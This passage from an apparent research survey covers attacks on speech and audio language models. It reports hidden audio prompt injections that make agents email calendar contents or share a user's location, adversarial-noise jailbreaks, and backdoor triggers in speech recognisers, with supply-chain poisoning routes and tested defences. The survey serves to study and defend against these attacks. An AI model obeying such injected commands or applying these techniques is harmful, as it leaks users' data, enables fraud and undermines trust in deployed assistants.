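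The warning also stopped the robot more often when it arrived in the same audio stream as the operator's commands. It did so in 6.7% to 12.2% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 2.2% to 3.9% when the operator typed the commands and only the warning was audio. This fits the bank test, where the agent had no separate channel for what the customer really wanted. False safety warnings are hard to defend against because a robot should obey real ones. In these tests, the prompts that made the models ignore false warnings also made them respond less to genuine hazards.

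*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) passed spoken commands through an unpoisoned Whisper model to a language model that steered a simulated wheeled robot. The added command sent the robot to the wrong zone in 96.7% to 100% of 30 runs, depending on the wording. In one version, Whisper's transcript had a word error rate of 91.7%, yet the robot went to the wrong zone in 29 runs, and the other run timed out. This suggests that a poisoned front end might not need to write its payload perfectly. But Dorzhiev transcribed each command only once and reused the text, so the 30 runs measure how consistently one language model responds to the same sentence.

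Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, instead put the backdoor in the language model and used a typed phrase as the trigger. In simulation and on a small physical robot, the backdoor caused a left turn against the user's instructions in 83% of cases on average. The backdoor had to produce commands in the exact format the motors accept. When the researchers poisoned only the model's written reasoning, the robot usually still did what the user asked.

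They then added a second language model to compare each command with the user's instruction before the robot moved. This cut the attack's success rate to 20% but increased the delay from under a second to 8 or 9 seconds. The same check would do little against a compromised speech front end. If the altered transcript requested a $5,000 transfer, the second model would compare the payment with that transcript and approve it. To catch the fraud, it would need the original recording or a transcript from a separate, clean model.

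## Experiments with hidden instructions that need no poisoned model

A transcript from a separate, clean model can expose a poisoned front end, but it protects less against hidden instructions, which work on models nobody has tampered with. Since 2025, researchers have used sound to silence unpoisoned audio language models, change the task they perform, and make agents send emails or share a phone's location. Most of these attacks required access to the model's design and weights, but playing disguised speech over the user's voice did not.

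### How noise can act as a command

An audio language model's encoder turns a recording into numbers, which the model uses to produce its reply. Two recordings that sound alike to a person can produce different numbers. Training teaches the encoder to handle speech and other ordinary sounds, but does little to determine how it responds to very unusual ones. An attacker can exploit this by altering a recording in a way that people hear as hiss or echo, but that moves the model's internal numbers towards those that lead to a chosen reply.

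The change can be faint because it is spread over many samples. One second of 16 kHz audio has 16,000 samples. Suppose, for simplicity, that each sample can push the model one unit towards or away from a command. Random pushes mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about $\sqrt{16{,}000} \approx 126$ units. If every push goes towards the command, the total is 16,000 units, although the noise is no louder.

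Real models also react very differently to random and designed noise. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) tried to jailbreak two audio language models, that is, to get them to answer harmful requests they normally refuse. Neither model answered any of the requests in clean speech or with random noise. With designed noise, Qwen2-Audio answered 79.5% of them and Llama-Omni 91.7%.

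In a disguised speech attack, the attacker takes a real spoken command and distorts it, speeds it up or says it in a language the user doesn't know. The attack succeeds if the model recognizes the command and the user doesn't.

### Altered recordings

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, studied attacks in which someone alters a recording that a user asks an assistant to process, such as the soundtrack of a video to be summarised. The attacker can't see or change the user's request, so the recording has to work whatever the user asks. The researchers tested each altered recording with 100 requests that they had not used to make it. They had the weights of all 13 target models, which included Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Voxtral-Mini.

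Chen and colleagues tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour. Five of these were claiming not to hear the audio, refusing an ordinary request, giving false information, including a malicious link and taking on a different identity. Average success rates for these five ranged from 84% to 94%. SpeechGPT was much harder to attack, with success rates of 15% to 42%. It converts sound into only 1,000 distinct codes, which the researchers think leaves an attacker fewer useful changes to choose from.

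The sixth was an unauthorised tool call, tested on the three models that could use tools. In the hardest test, the model had to read the user's calendar and email the contents to the attacker. This worked 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The other tool attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

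Chen and colleagues fed all the recordings in as files and used no human listeners. They disguised the changes as the natural echo of a room, and software measured the remaining distortion at less than 1/700 of the recording's power. This figure excludes the echo itself, because they compared each altered recording with a version that already had echo. Echo would seem normal in a meeting but might stand out in a studio recording. The headline of CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* overstates the result, because people can hear these recordings, though they may not notice anything wrong.

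A simpler attack puts the same short sound in front of any recording. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) used such a sound to make Qwen2-Audio output nothing for 99.9% of LibriSpeech recordings. It also worked on at least 96.7% of recordings in three other English collections and on 74.0% of German recordings. With Granite-Speech, a sound worked 98.5% of the time when the model always chose the most likely next word, but only 46.0% of the time when the model compared several possible transcripts.

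Another sound made Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech despite a typed instruction to translate it into French. The word error rate was 6.3%, compared with 5.2% when the instruction was to transcribe.

Ma and colleagues also made sounds meant to silence Qwen2-Audio only for certain speakers or languages. Each row below describes a different sound.

| Speech to silence | Speech to leave alone | Silenced as intended | Silenced by mistake |
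|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 92.2% | 14.7% |
| Men | Women | 71.2% | 0.3% |
| English | French | 85.4% | 0.0% |
| French | English | 62.1% | 2.6% |
| English | Chinese | 85.4% | 0.0% |
| Chinese | English | 92.6% | 0.0% |

These sounds work like a backdoor because the model misbehaves only under a condition the attacker chose. The attack needed no poisoning because the model already detects the speaker's sex and language. Ma and colleagues needed the model's weights to make the sounds, tested them only as audio files, and did not try any defences.

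### Commercial services

Chen and colleagues also attacked three hosted models: Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft Azure, and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini and Voxtral-Small. For each misbehaviour, they took 50 attack recordings that had worked on a model on their own computers and sent them to the services.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini | Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
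| Refuses an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Includes a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on another identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Makes an unauthorised tool call | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These results include only attacks that had already worked, but a real attacker could test recordings in the same way. The attacks also relied on the internals of related models. The researchers had local versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. For Voxtral-Small, they reused recordings made for Voxtral-Mini, which has the same encoder but a different language model. The reused recordings worked for many attacks, but rarely for those involving a malicious link, which has to be exactly right.

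The researchers supplied the tools themselves, so they tested commercial models rather than finished products with their own safeguards. They reported the weaknesses to both companies.

### Warnings, checks and repairs

No defences existed specifically for this attack, so Chen and colleagues adapted several from related work. They tested the first two in the table on Voxtral-Mini.

| Defence | Result | What remained |
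|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt, with examples of attacks | Success fell by less than 7 points, except for refusals and malicious links | Most attacks |
| Asking the model whether its reply fits the request | Detected 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms | 72% undetected |
| Hiding part of the audio and measuring how the model's predictions change | AUROC of 71% to 85% | Equal error rate of 21% to 36% |
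| Filtering or otherwise degrading the audio and measuring the same change | AUROC below 60% | Little better than guessing |
| Checking the model's attention | Detected 93% of attacks | 7% undetected, or 31% with an adaptive attacker |

When the model checked its own replies, it missed almost all the false refusals and claims that it couldn't hear the recording. This is unsurprising, since such a claim is a believable answer to a question about a recording.

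The attention check looks at how the model produced its reply. For each word it generates, a model gives every part of its input a weight. The altered recordings drew weight away from the user's request. If $W_{\text{data}}$ lists the weights on the recording and $W_{\text{ctx}}$ those on the request, across all the model's layers, the detector computes

$$D = W_{\text{data}} - W_{\text{ctx}}.$$

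It then reduces this long list to a few numbers, and a simple classifier separates normal recordings from altered ones.

Its alarms were correct 98% of the time, but that figure depends on how common attacks were in the test. If attacks made up half the recordings, about 1.9% of the harmless recordings set off an alarm. At that rate, about 95% of the alarms would be false in a service where one recording in a thousand is an attack.

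Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who tried to avoid detection by drawing less attention to the altered audio. The detector then caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. An operator could still use the detector to flag recordings for review, but not as the only safeguard.

Djanibekov and colleagues tried to repair the model's response instead of detecting the attack. They first identified the neurons, or individual units in the network, that designed noise affects most. If $A_i(x_n)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ at position $n$ in a clean input of length $L$, and $\delta_n$ is the change that the noise makes there, the neuron's sensitivity is

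$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\left|A_i(x_n+\delta_n)-A_i(x_n)\right|.$$

In use, the defender has no clean copy of the recording, so software removes as much noise as it can. The model processes the cleaned version, and the defence copies the activity of the most sensitive neurons into the model's run on the original recording, where the other neurons still respond to the full sound.

According to MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, the repair stopped nearly 99% of jailbreaks on Qwen2-Audio when it covered 5% to 20% of the language model's neurons. The model scored 6.80 to 6.83 for useful conversation with the repair, compared with 6.77 without a defence. Removing noise from the recording instead lowered the score to 6.28. The main drawback of the repair is that the model takes about three times as long to run.

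The 99% figure calls for caution because the scoring counted some garbled replies as safe. The tests also used recordings that had already jailbroken the undefended model, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts to the defence. The tests covered only users trying to get forbidden answers. An agent has no general reason to refuse to send an email, so a defence that restores refusals might not stop a hidden instruction to send one.

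### Noise through a loudspeaker

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2-Audio's weights to design noise that made the model output "Hey Qwen", either alone or followed by a request to delete calendar events or send money. When they fed in the noise as a file, the model produced the exact words every time.

They then played the noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. At first the attack never worked. Once they had designed the noise to withstand the distortion of playback and recording, all ten outputs contained the target phrase. Those outputs differed only in the model's random sampling, so they don't show whether the attack works in different rooms. The model also only wrote the phrase, and the test included no wake-word detector, calendar or payment tool.

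Other noise was meant to disrupt the transcription of a user's speech. When added to audio files, it caused a word error rate of 55%, compared with 21% for equally loud random noise, measured against the model's own transcripts of the clean speech. It also made transcripts worse when played over the air.

The "Hey Qwen" attack still succeeded every time when the model was told to ignore background noise. Changing the audio before the model received it was a more effective defense.

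| Change to the audio | Success, original file | Success, after loudspeaker and iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate raised or lowered by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Compression with EnCodec | 0% to 50% | 0% |

EnCodec is a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs sound, which removes fine detail that the attack needs. The 50% figure is for its lightest compression setting, and every other setting stopped the attack completely. The researchers did not measure how any of these changes affected ordinary speech. They also hadn't designed the noise to withstand these defences. Shifts in timing had defeated the noise until they designed it to survive them, and they expect that attackers could probably get around EnCodec in a similar way.

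Noise played through a loudspeaker seems more fragile than noise supplied as an audio file, probably because the loudspeaker and microphone have already weakened it. Defences that work well against played noise may therefore do worse when an attacker can upload audio directly.

### Talking over the user

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still try disguised speech. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed disguised commands with a user's own speech and tested 11 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, three versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o's audio model. The models had simulated tools for tasks such as controlling a home or managing money. Another language model helped judge whether each agent had followed the attacker's command.

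In mixed audio files, the commands succeeded 49.4% of the time, averaged over the models and ten disguises. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, at 69.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, at 27.0%. But Flash-Lite completed only 42.0% of users' requests even without an attack, compared with 93.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its low rate may be partly due to an inability to follow spoken instructions.

Commands in a foreign language succeeded 72.4% of the time, those in a dialect 56.2%, and whispered ones only 5.8%. Commands carried by ultrasound had the highest success rate, 81.6%, but the test used audio files, so it doesn't show that a real microphone would pick them up. Under attack, the agents completed the user's own request 25.2% of the time on average, down from 76.0%. A user whose request fails may suspect a problem, though perhaps not an attack.

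Liu and colleagues then played the mixtures over the air. At half a metre, average success was 69% with the loudspeaker facing the device and 28% with it at a right angle. They also tried a foreign-language command on three models at distances from 2 to 5 m. It worked in 10 of the 12 combinations, too few to give a reliable success rate.

The researchers ran their listening test on a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent. Twenty volunteers from their laboratory, aged 20 to 40, asked the phone to check the weather and plan a route while the researchers played hidden commands at times the volunteers didn't know in advance. The volunteers seldom noticed the ultrasonic commands, and the phone carried out about 60% of them. They often noticed distorted commands. When the commands were in dialects or foreign languages, they tended to notice a voice without understanding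 it, which might not worry anyone in a café.

In one demonstration, the phone shared the user's live location and texted the link to the attacker. The researchers reported their findings to the teams behind Doubao and Qwen. The ultrasonic attacks required a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker, but anyone can play a foreign-language command from a phone.

Two defences that added instructions to the prompt helped somewhat on Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the model used for the comparison. Liu and colleagues' own defence lowered success further by checking the sound before the agent acts. It separates the recording into two tracks and computes a voice fingerprint for each, $e_1$ for the main speaker and $e_2$ for the other sound. If $r$ is the loudness of the second track relative to the first, the defence blocks the request when

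$$r > \delta, \qquad \cos(e_1, e_2) < \tau(r),$$

and a transcript of the second track contains more than a laugh or a stray word. The first condition ignores tracks that are nearly silent, and the second requires the voices to be different enough. The threshold $\tau$ depends on loudness because fingerprints of faint voices are less reliable. The user doesn't have to register a voice in advance.

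Across the ten disguises, average attack success fell from 49.4% to 13.9%. Foreign-language commands still worked 29.0% of the time and ultrasonic ones 34.0%. The false alarm rate was 1.5% or less in recordings of a station, traffic, a bus and a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting, where other people's conversation can look like an attack. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm when this happens, but in a meeting users would have to confirm about a third of their requests, which is a lot. They also warn that the check is less reliable if the attacker plays back or clones the user's own voice, which they didn't test.

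### Compared with backdoors

An attacker who uses a hidden instruction doesn't have to get a poisoned model into a product, and one altered video can reach every user of a popular model. But the attacker has to deliver the sound each time, whereas in the attack by Krčo and colleagues, the victim's own speech was enough.

Designed noise usually has to be made for the target model or a closely related one, so a model update may make it useless. The recordings made for Voxtral-Mini lost much of their effect on Voxtral-Small, even though the two models share an encoder. Disguised speech is less tied to one model because it relies on the ability to understand unclear or foreign speech, which developers are trying to improve.

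Defences against hidden instructions may not work against backdoors. Comparing voices can expose a second speaker who talks over the user, but not a backdoor that the user's own voice sets off. Compression might destroy a trigger made of fine detail in the sound, but it has to preserve a trigger such as a siren or a person's voice for the audio to remain useful.

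## Trials in real rooms, and evidence from products and supply chains

In most experiments so far, researchers added the trigger to an audio file, and the model received the file unchanged. Outside the laboratory, a trigger may have to pass through a loudspeaker, a room, a microphone and the device's software, all of which alter it. In published trials, this reduced the success rates of some triggers by a third and had almost no effect on others. An attacker also has to get a poisoned model into a product, and there is much less evidence about that step.

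### What playback does to a trigger

When someone plays a sound in a room, the microphone picks up the direct sound and then its echoes from the walls, floor and furniture. If $x$ is the sound that leaves the loudspeaker, the microphone receives

$$y(t) = \sum_{k \ge 0} h(k)\,x(t-k) + n(t),$$

where $h(k)$ is the strength of the sound that arrives $k$ samples late and $n$ is background noise. The list of values in $h$ is the room impulse response, which depends on the room and on where the loudspeaker and microphone are. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, use this equation to explain why triggers fail over the air. The network learned to react to $x$, but it receives $y$.

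Distance makes this worse because the direct sound weakens while the background noise stays as loud as before. In open air, doubling the distance cuts the power of the direct sound to about a quarter, so at 4 m it has about 1/64 of the power it had at 0.5 m.

The device's noise suppression software can also remove a trigger. It is designed to keep speech and discard everything else, which often includes the trigger. It may work better on a sound that playback has already weakened, as it did against the noise that Sadasivan and colleagues designed.

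Chen and colleagues reproduced four older kinds of trigger to compare with their own, and played them to six small networks, three that recognise commands and three that recognise speakers. An audible tone and an ultrasonic one lost much of their effect. A burst of background noise still worked, but two of the networks poisoned with it became much worse at recognising ordinary speech. A computer-designed noise meant to survive playback worked 35% to 98% of the time, depending on the network. Because these were reproductions, the attacks' original designers might have got better results.

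### A room's echo as the trigger

Chen and colleagues' attack, TrojanRoom, uses the echo of a particular room as the trigger. The attacker only has to speak normally in that room. But everyone's speech there picks up the same echo, so ordinary users could set off the backdoor too. To prevent this, the researchers poisoned recordings of only one word or one speaker that the system would normally treat as unknown. The backdoor then requires both the echo and the attacker's word or voice.

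An attacker measuring a room's echo with special equipment would look suspicious, so Chen and colleagues estimated the echo from the room's size and materials and the positions of the speaker and the device. They tested the attack in five rooms, the smallest about 3.5 by 3.2 m and the largest 9.4 by 7.2 m. The rooms' reverberation times (the time a sound takes to fall to a millionth of its energy) ranged from 0.56 to 1.97 seconds.

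When a loudspeaker took the attacker's place 1.5 m from the microphone, the attack succeeded on average 92.9% to 98.5% of the time on the command networks and 97.4% to 100% on the speaker networks. Accuracy on other speech fell by less than 3 percentage points.

The attack worked less consistently when real people spoke. Five volunteers each spoke 200 short commands and 50 longer utterances at the same distance. Average success ranged from 43.4% to 95.1% on the command networks and from 85.7% to 100% on the speaker networks. The loudspeaker results therefore overstate how reliably a person could use the attack against some command systems.

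In one trial, researchers moved a loudspeaker to 41 positions in a room, some of them more than 5 m from the microphone. The attack's success rate on a command network ranged from 63.4% to 97.8%. It tended to be lower near the microphone because there is less echo close up, although moving closer usually helps an attacker.

Adding or removing a few chairs made little difference, but rearranging the desks and chairs caused a large drop in the success rate. Chen and colleagues also simulated using a backdoor in a different room from the one it was made for. On a command network, it worked 36.7% to 68.8% of the time in a room of similar size and materials, and usually much less often in other rooms. As long as nobody rearranged the furniture, a device fixed to the wall of a meeting room would be a better target than a bank's phone line, which the attacker would have to call from the right room.

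In Chen and colleagues' tests, echo cancellation could weaken the trigger, but it made ordinary speech from across the room harder to recognise. The defence also needed a copy of the speech without echo, which a device in a room doesn't have.

Wang and colleagues played 60 recordings, covering three kinds of trigger, to three phones in one meeting room. The echo trigger still worked more than 90% of the time on average, though three of the researchers had also worked on TrojanRoom.

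### A designed noise in a lab and a restaurant

*FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a short noise that the attacker plays while somebody is speaking. The attacker alters only training recordings of the target word and leaves their labels correct. Attacks that keep the labels correct are usually weak, so Lan and colleagues strengthened theirs by computing a noise that a similar network already tended to mistake for the target word. In tests on audio files of ten English words, this noise succeeded 99.8% of the time, while a whistle succeeded at most 57% of the time.

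The researchers then played the poisoned recordings from an iPhone 13 to a MacBook 1 m away, in a lab room and in a restaurant. The lab room had noise from keyboards, footsteps and conversation. The restaurant also had noise from machines and cutlery.

| Test with English words | Background noise | Accuracy on ordinary speech | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | none added | 97.2% | 99.8% |
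| Lab room | 38 dB | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Restaurant | 50 dB | 72.7% | 63.6% |

Lan and colleagues played all their recordings at about 55 dB. If that was the level at the microphone, the recordings had about 50 times the power of the background noise in the lab, but only about three times in the restaurant. Between the lab and the restaurant, accuracy on ordinary speech fell by 22 percentage points and attack success fell by 19, so a room noisy enough to stop this attack would also make the system nearly useless.

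Success fell further at 2 and 4 m, especially in the restaurant. It also varied with the equipment. The paper's introduction gives success rates above 80% in a quiet place and above 60% in a noisy one, but the rates were 75.2% and 59.4% with a Dell laptop as the microphone and a set of Persian words. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* reports a loss from playback similar to the one in the lab room.

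Six people also spoke commands in the lab room while the phone played the trigger, and the attack succeeded more than 79% of the time for each of them. However, the trigger was by default about as loud as normal conversation. In a separate listening test, 68% of participants thought the poisoned recordings were clean, compared with 78.4% for recordings that really were clean. The trigger in that test was far fainter than the speech, so the result is little evidence that people in the lab room would have overlooked the sound.

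*MasterKey* (2023) reports a backdoor in speaker verification, which is closer to what a bank uses to check callers. The backdoor worked over the air and over a telephone line. The attack always succeeded when 15% of the training data was poisoned, but only about half the time when 3% was.

### Trials in 2026

These older trials used small networks that choose from a list or compare voices, while more recent ones have tested large transcription models. In *GhostWord*, Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that change a single word. Each trigger is a short burst of noise tied to one word, and when the burst coincides with any spoken word, the model writes the tied word instead. For example, "denied" could be transcribed as "allowed". The rest of the sentence stays the same, so the poisoned training data doesn't keep repeating one suspicious sentence.

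Nafez and colleagues played 50 English sentences and the triggers in a small office, with the loudspeaker 1.5 m from the microphone. The attack succeeded 89.2% of the time on Whisper-medium and 82.5% on MMS, a multilingual transcription model. When the models received the audio as files instead, the success rates averaged 93.2% for Whisper and 82.8% for MMS over four sets of target words. With 50 sentences, the margin of error for Whisper is roughly nine points, so playback may have lowered its success rate by more than ten points or not at all.

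The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. The victim's speech was a recording, so the researchers knew when each word was coming, whereas an attacker in the room would have to guess. The model also received the sound without noise suppression, which phones and meeting software often apply.

The researchers suggest solving the timing problem by delaying the audio for a few seconds and inserting the noise digitally. This worked 90.0% of the time on Whisper and 84.1% on MMS. But it requires control of the audio between the microphone and the model, and an attacker with that control could insert a spoken command and wouldn't need a backdoor.

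Yun and colleagues tested their siren backdoor by playing 204 recordings from an iPad to a MacBook 1 m away. In the last test, a second loudspeaker on the opposite side of the microphone played the siren. The table gives word error rates for transcription.

| Test | Unpoisoned encoder | Poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| File, no siren | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| Played, no siren | 15.3% | 16.6% |
| File, siren | 13.8% | 99.9% |
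| Played, siren from the same loudspeaker | 25.1% | 80.7% |
| Played, siren from a second loudspeaker | 24.8% | 82.7% |

The backdoor clearly survived playback in the room, but the siren also caused some errors on its own. For playback, Yun and colleagues made the siren and the speech sound about equally loud, while in the files the siren had about a tenth of the speech's power. A siren as faint as in the files might have had less effect over the air.

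In *Ouroboros*, the poisoned model is the noise-suppression software and the trigger is clean speech, so background noise should protect the user. The researchers made their 60 test recordings in a room with 30 dB of noise or less, which is quieter than Lan and colleagues' lab. They didn't test how much noise keeps the backdoor inactive, so it is unclear whether an ordinary office would be quiet enough to activate it.

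All of these trials used the researchers' own copies of models. None tested whether a trigger played in a room could make a complete commercial agent take an action.

### How poisoned audio could enter training

Wen and colleagues point out that good training data and computing power are scarce, which leads researchers to use other people's data and open models. An attacker could exploit this reliance in several ways.

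**Crowdsourced speech.** Nafez and colleagues used Common Voice, a public collection in which volunteers read displayed sentences and other volunteers check the recordings against the text. Anyone can contribute, but contributors can't choose their own transcripts, and a careful listener would reject a recording that said "denied" when the text said "allowed". Lan and colleagues' method fits this route better because its labels are correct. But by default they altered 70% of the recordings of the target word, which would be hard for one contributor to a large collection. In tests on audio files, the attack's success rate stayed above 80% when they altered fewer recordings, down to 10%.

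An attacker could more easily publish an altered copy of a trusted collection, perhaps adding noisy recordings to make it more attractive, as in the scenario Bartolini and colleagues studied. Nafez and colleagues also poisoned their own copy and did not try to get poisoned recordings past Common Voice's volunteers.

**Scraped recordings.** Many large training datasets are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the files. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, found that some domains on such lists had expired, so anyone could buy them and supply different files to later downloaders. The team estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets.

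They did not test audio. A list of podcasts on small websites might have the same weakness, but a list of videos on one large platform would be harder to attack, because an attacker could not buy the platform's domain.

Whether 0.01% is enough depends on whether a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) studied this in text models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size write gibberish after a certain phrase, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

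Souly and colleagues did not test audio either. If their result carries over to audio, an attacker might need only 250 ten-second recordings, or about 42 minutes of sound, even for a 100,000-hour collection. Bartolini and colleagues and Lin and colleagues succeeded with few poisoned recordings, but their clean datasets were small too, so their studies don't show whether the result carries over. A better test would keep the number of poisoned recordings fixed while adding clean ones, and measure how often the trigger still worked.

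Developers often mix their recordings with echoes and background sounds from public collections to prepare a model for real rooms. Chen and colleagues added their trigger at this step, when extra echo would seem normal. They also had to change the labels, so an attacker could not plant this backdoor just by supplying a harmless-looking set of echoes.

An attacker who publishes a finished model for others to download doesn't have to get poisoned data into anyone else's training set. Yun and colleagues altered public encoders without the original training data, and the backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning. A complete transcription model is riskier still if a developer uses it as downloaded, because there is no further training that might weaken the backdoor. Publishing a model would suit the voice-triggered backdoor that Krčo and colleagues created, since planting it requires control of the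 training, not just the data.

These studies show that the routes are technically possible. They did not measure how many developers would choose an altered model over the official one, or how often a company's own checks would catch it.

### Accidents, demonstrations and attacks

Researchers planted all the audio backdoors in these studies themselves. They don't report finding any planted by someone else or any in a product on sale, but they weren't looking for them, so the studies are little evidence about whether such backdoors exist.

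Other events are easy to mistake for backdoor attacks. An assistant may wake up because a line on television sounded like its name, with no attacker involved. Researchers have also made commercial assistants and hosted models follow hidden instructions, which requires no poisoning. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, demonstrated attacks that use a victim's loudspeaker to send commands to the victim's microphone. "Trojan" often means a backdoor in this research, but in that title it refers to the hidden sound. The "real-world scenarios" in *MasterKey* were also researchers' tests rather than crimes.

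To confirm a real backdoor attack, investigators would need the original recording and the model that processed it, so that they could compare that model's output with a clean model's. A company that keeps only transcripts could not make this comparison. The comparison would still not show who planted the backdoor or whether anyone triggered it on purpose.

A lack of reports about a product is weak evidence that it is safe if the backdoor would be hard to notice. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 2% chance that a product has a backdoor, and that users would detect and report it 10% of the time. After a year with no reports, the chance is

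$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98} \approx 1.8\%.$$

The lack of reports has barely changed the estimate. If users would report the backdoor 95% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.1%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a lack of reports is better evidence against some backdoors than others. Users would soon complain about a backdoor that stopped a popular assistant from working whenever a siren passed, though they might take it for an ordinary fault. If a backdoor reacted only to a single customer's voice, nobody else would be affected, and the bank might treat that customer's complaint as an isolated mistake.

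## Tests of filters and detectors on incoming sound

A company that doesn't know whether its speech model has a backdoor can still control the sound the model receives. A filter changes every recording to try to remove any trigger. A detector flags recordings that seem to contain one, so the company can reject them or ask the customer to confirm. In published tests, filters worked well against triggers that were noises but often failed when the trigger was a change in the speech itself. Detectors worked on more kinds of trigger, but nearly all the tests used small classifiers. Where attacks are rare, false alarms would also far outnumber real detections.

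### Voice activity detection

Voice activity detection is software that keeps the parts of a recording that contain speech and discards the rest, usually to spare the speech model unnecessary work. It cuts the recording into short chunks $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and gives each one a score $c(w_i)$ for how likely it is to contain speech. It then joins up the chunks that reach a threshold $\mu$:

$$w_{\text{clean}} = \text{all } w_i \text{ with } c(w_i) \ge \mu, \text{ in their original order}.$$

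Lin and colleagues tested Silero VAD, a free voice activity detector, on the three audio language models they had backdoored to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger was present. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to triggered requests.

| Trigger | Average, no filter | Average, filter | Qwen2-Audio, filter | Qwen2.5-Omni, filter | MiniCPM-o, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
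| Noise | 88.7% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Speed | 100% | 83.3% | 55.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Emotion | 100% | 76.3% | 35.0% | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% | 15.0% | 42.2% | 68.0% |

The filter almost eliminated the noise trigger on every model. For the speed and emotion triggers, the drop in the average came almost entirely from Qwen2-Audio, and the other two models stayed nearly as vulnerable as before. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference, but cutting out pauses changes a recording's pace, and Qwen2-Audio's backdoors may have depended more on pace. The filter did little harm to normal behaviour in these tests. For each of these four triggers, the backdoored models still refused, on average, at least 97.7% of harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger.

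The noise result is better than the method would suggest. The filter keeps or drops each chunk of audio whole, so noise underneath a word stays in the recording. The models had probably learned to react to the noise in pauses or at the ends of the recording, where the filter could remove it. The result may not hold for a backdoor that reacts to noise during speech.

Bartolini and colleagues tested the same program on Whisper Tiny and looked for the best settings. They used five poisoned models, each with its own trigger sound and payload, and trained each one five times. They noticed that turning a recording down lowered the scores of non-speech sounds but hardly changed those of speech. Their defence therefore reduces the volume, scores each chunk, discards the low-scoring ones and restores the volume before passing the result to Whisper.

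The defence almost eliminated the finger snap and the hydraulic lift as triggers at every threshold Bartolini and colleagues tried. The car horn and the two forklift alarms were harder to remove when they came just after speech or over background conversation. In the worst case, a car horn after speech, the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%. The researchers suspect that this is because Silero's score for each chunk also depends on the chunks before it, so a sudden horn after a long sentence may still score high enough to pass as speech. Turning the volume down further usually made the defence stronger, but they were puzzled to find that it made the defence weaker against a finger snap after speech.

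Stricter settings removed more triggers but also more speech. Without the filter, the word error rate on clean recordings was 1%. The researchers' recommended settings raised it to 4%, and the worst settings raised it to 9.5%. Filtering and transcription together took much less time than the recording lasted, so speed was not a problem.

*PaddingBack* is a backdoor triggered by short stretches of silence. Its designers found that voice activity detection did not stop it. Bartolini and colleagues point out that the designers gave little information about how they configured the detector, so better settings might have changed the result.

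### Triggers in the speech itself

Let $s$ be somebody's speech, $t$ an added sound, and $T$ a change to the speech, such as a faster pace. A triggered recording is then one of

$$x' = s + t \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = T(s).$$

If the trigger is a sound $t$ added to the speech $s$, a perfect filter would remove $t$ and leave $s$. If the trigger is a change to the speech itself, there is no separate sound to remove. The altered speech $T(s)$ is still speech, so a filter that keeps speech will keep it. Recovering $s$ would require knowing what the attacker had changed.

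A defender can instead degrade every recording slightly to try to disable the trigger. Xiong and colleagues list filtering, changing the sampling rate, rounding the samples more coarsely and compression as ways to do this, and warn that these methods can also make clean speech harder to recognise. Some triggers are fragile enough for this to work. According to Wang and colleagues, the trigger in TrojanModel, an attack on transcription, stops working after a low-pass filter or a change of sampling rate. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that nobody has proposed a defence specifically for TrojanModel, but general processing may be enough.

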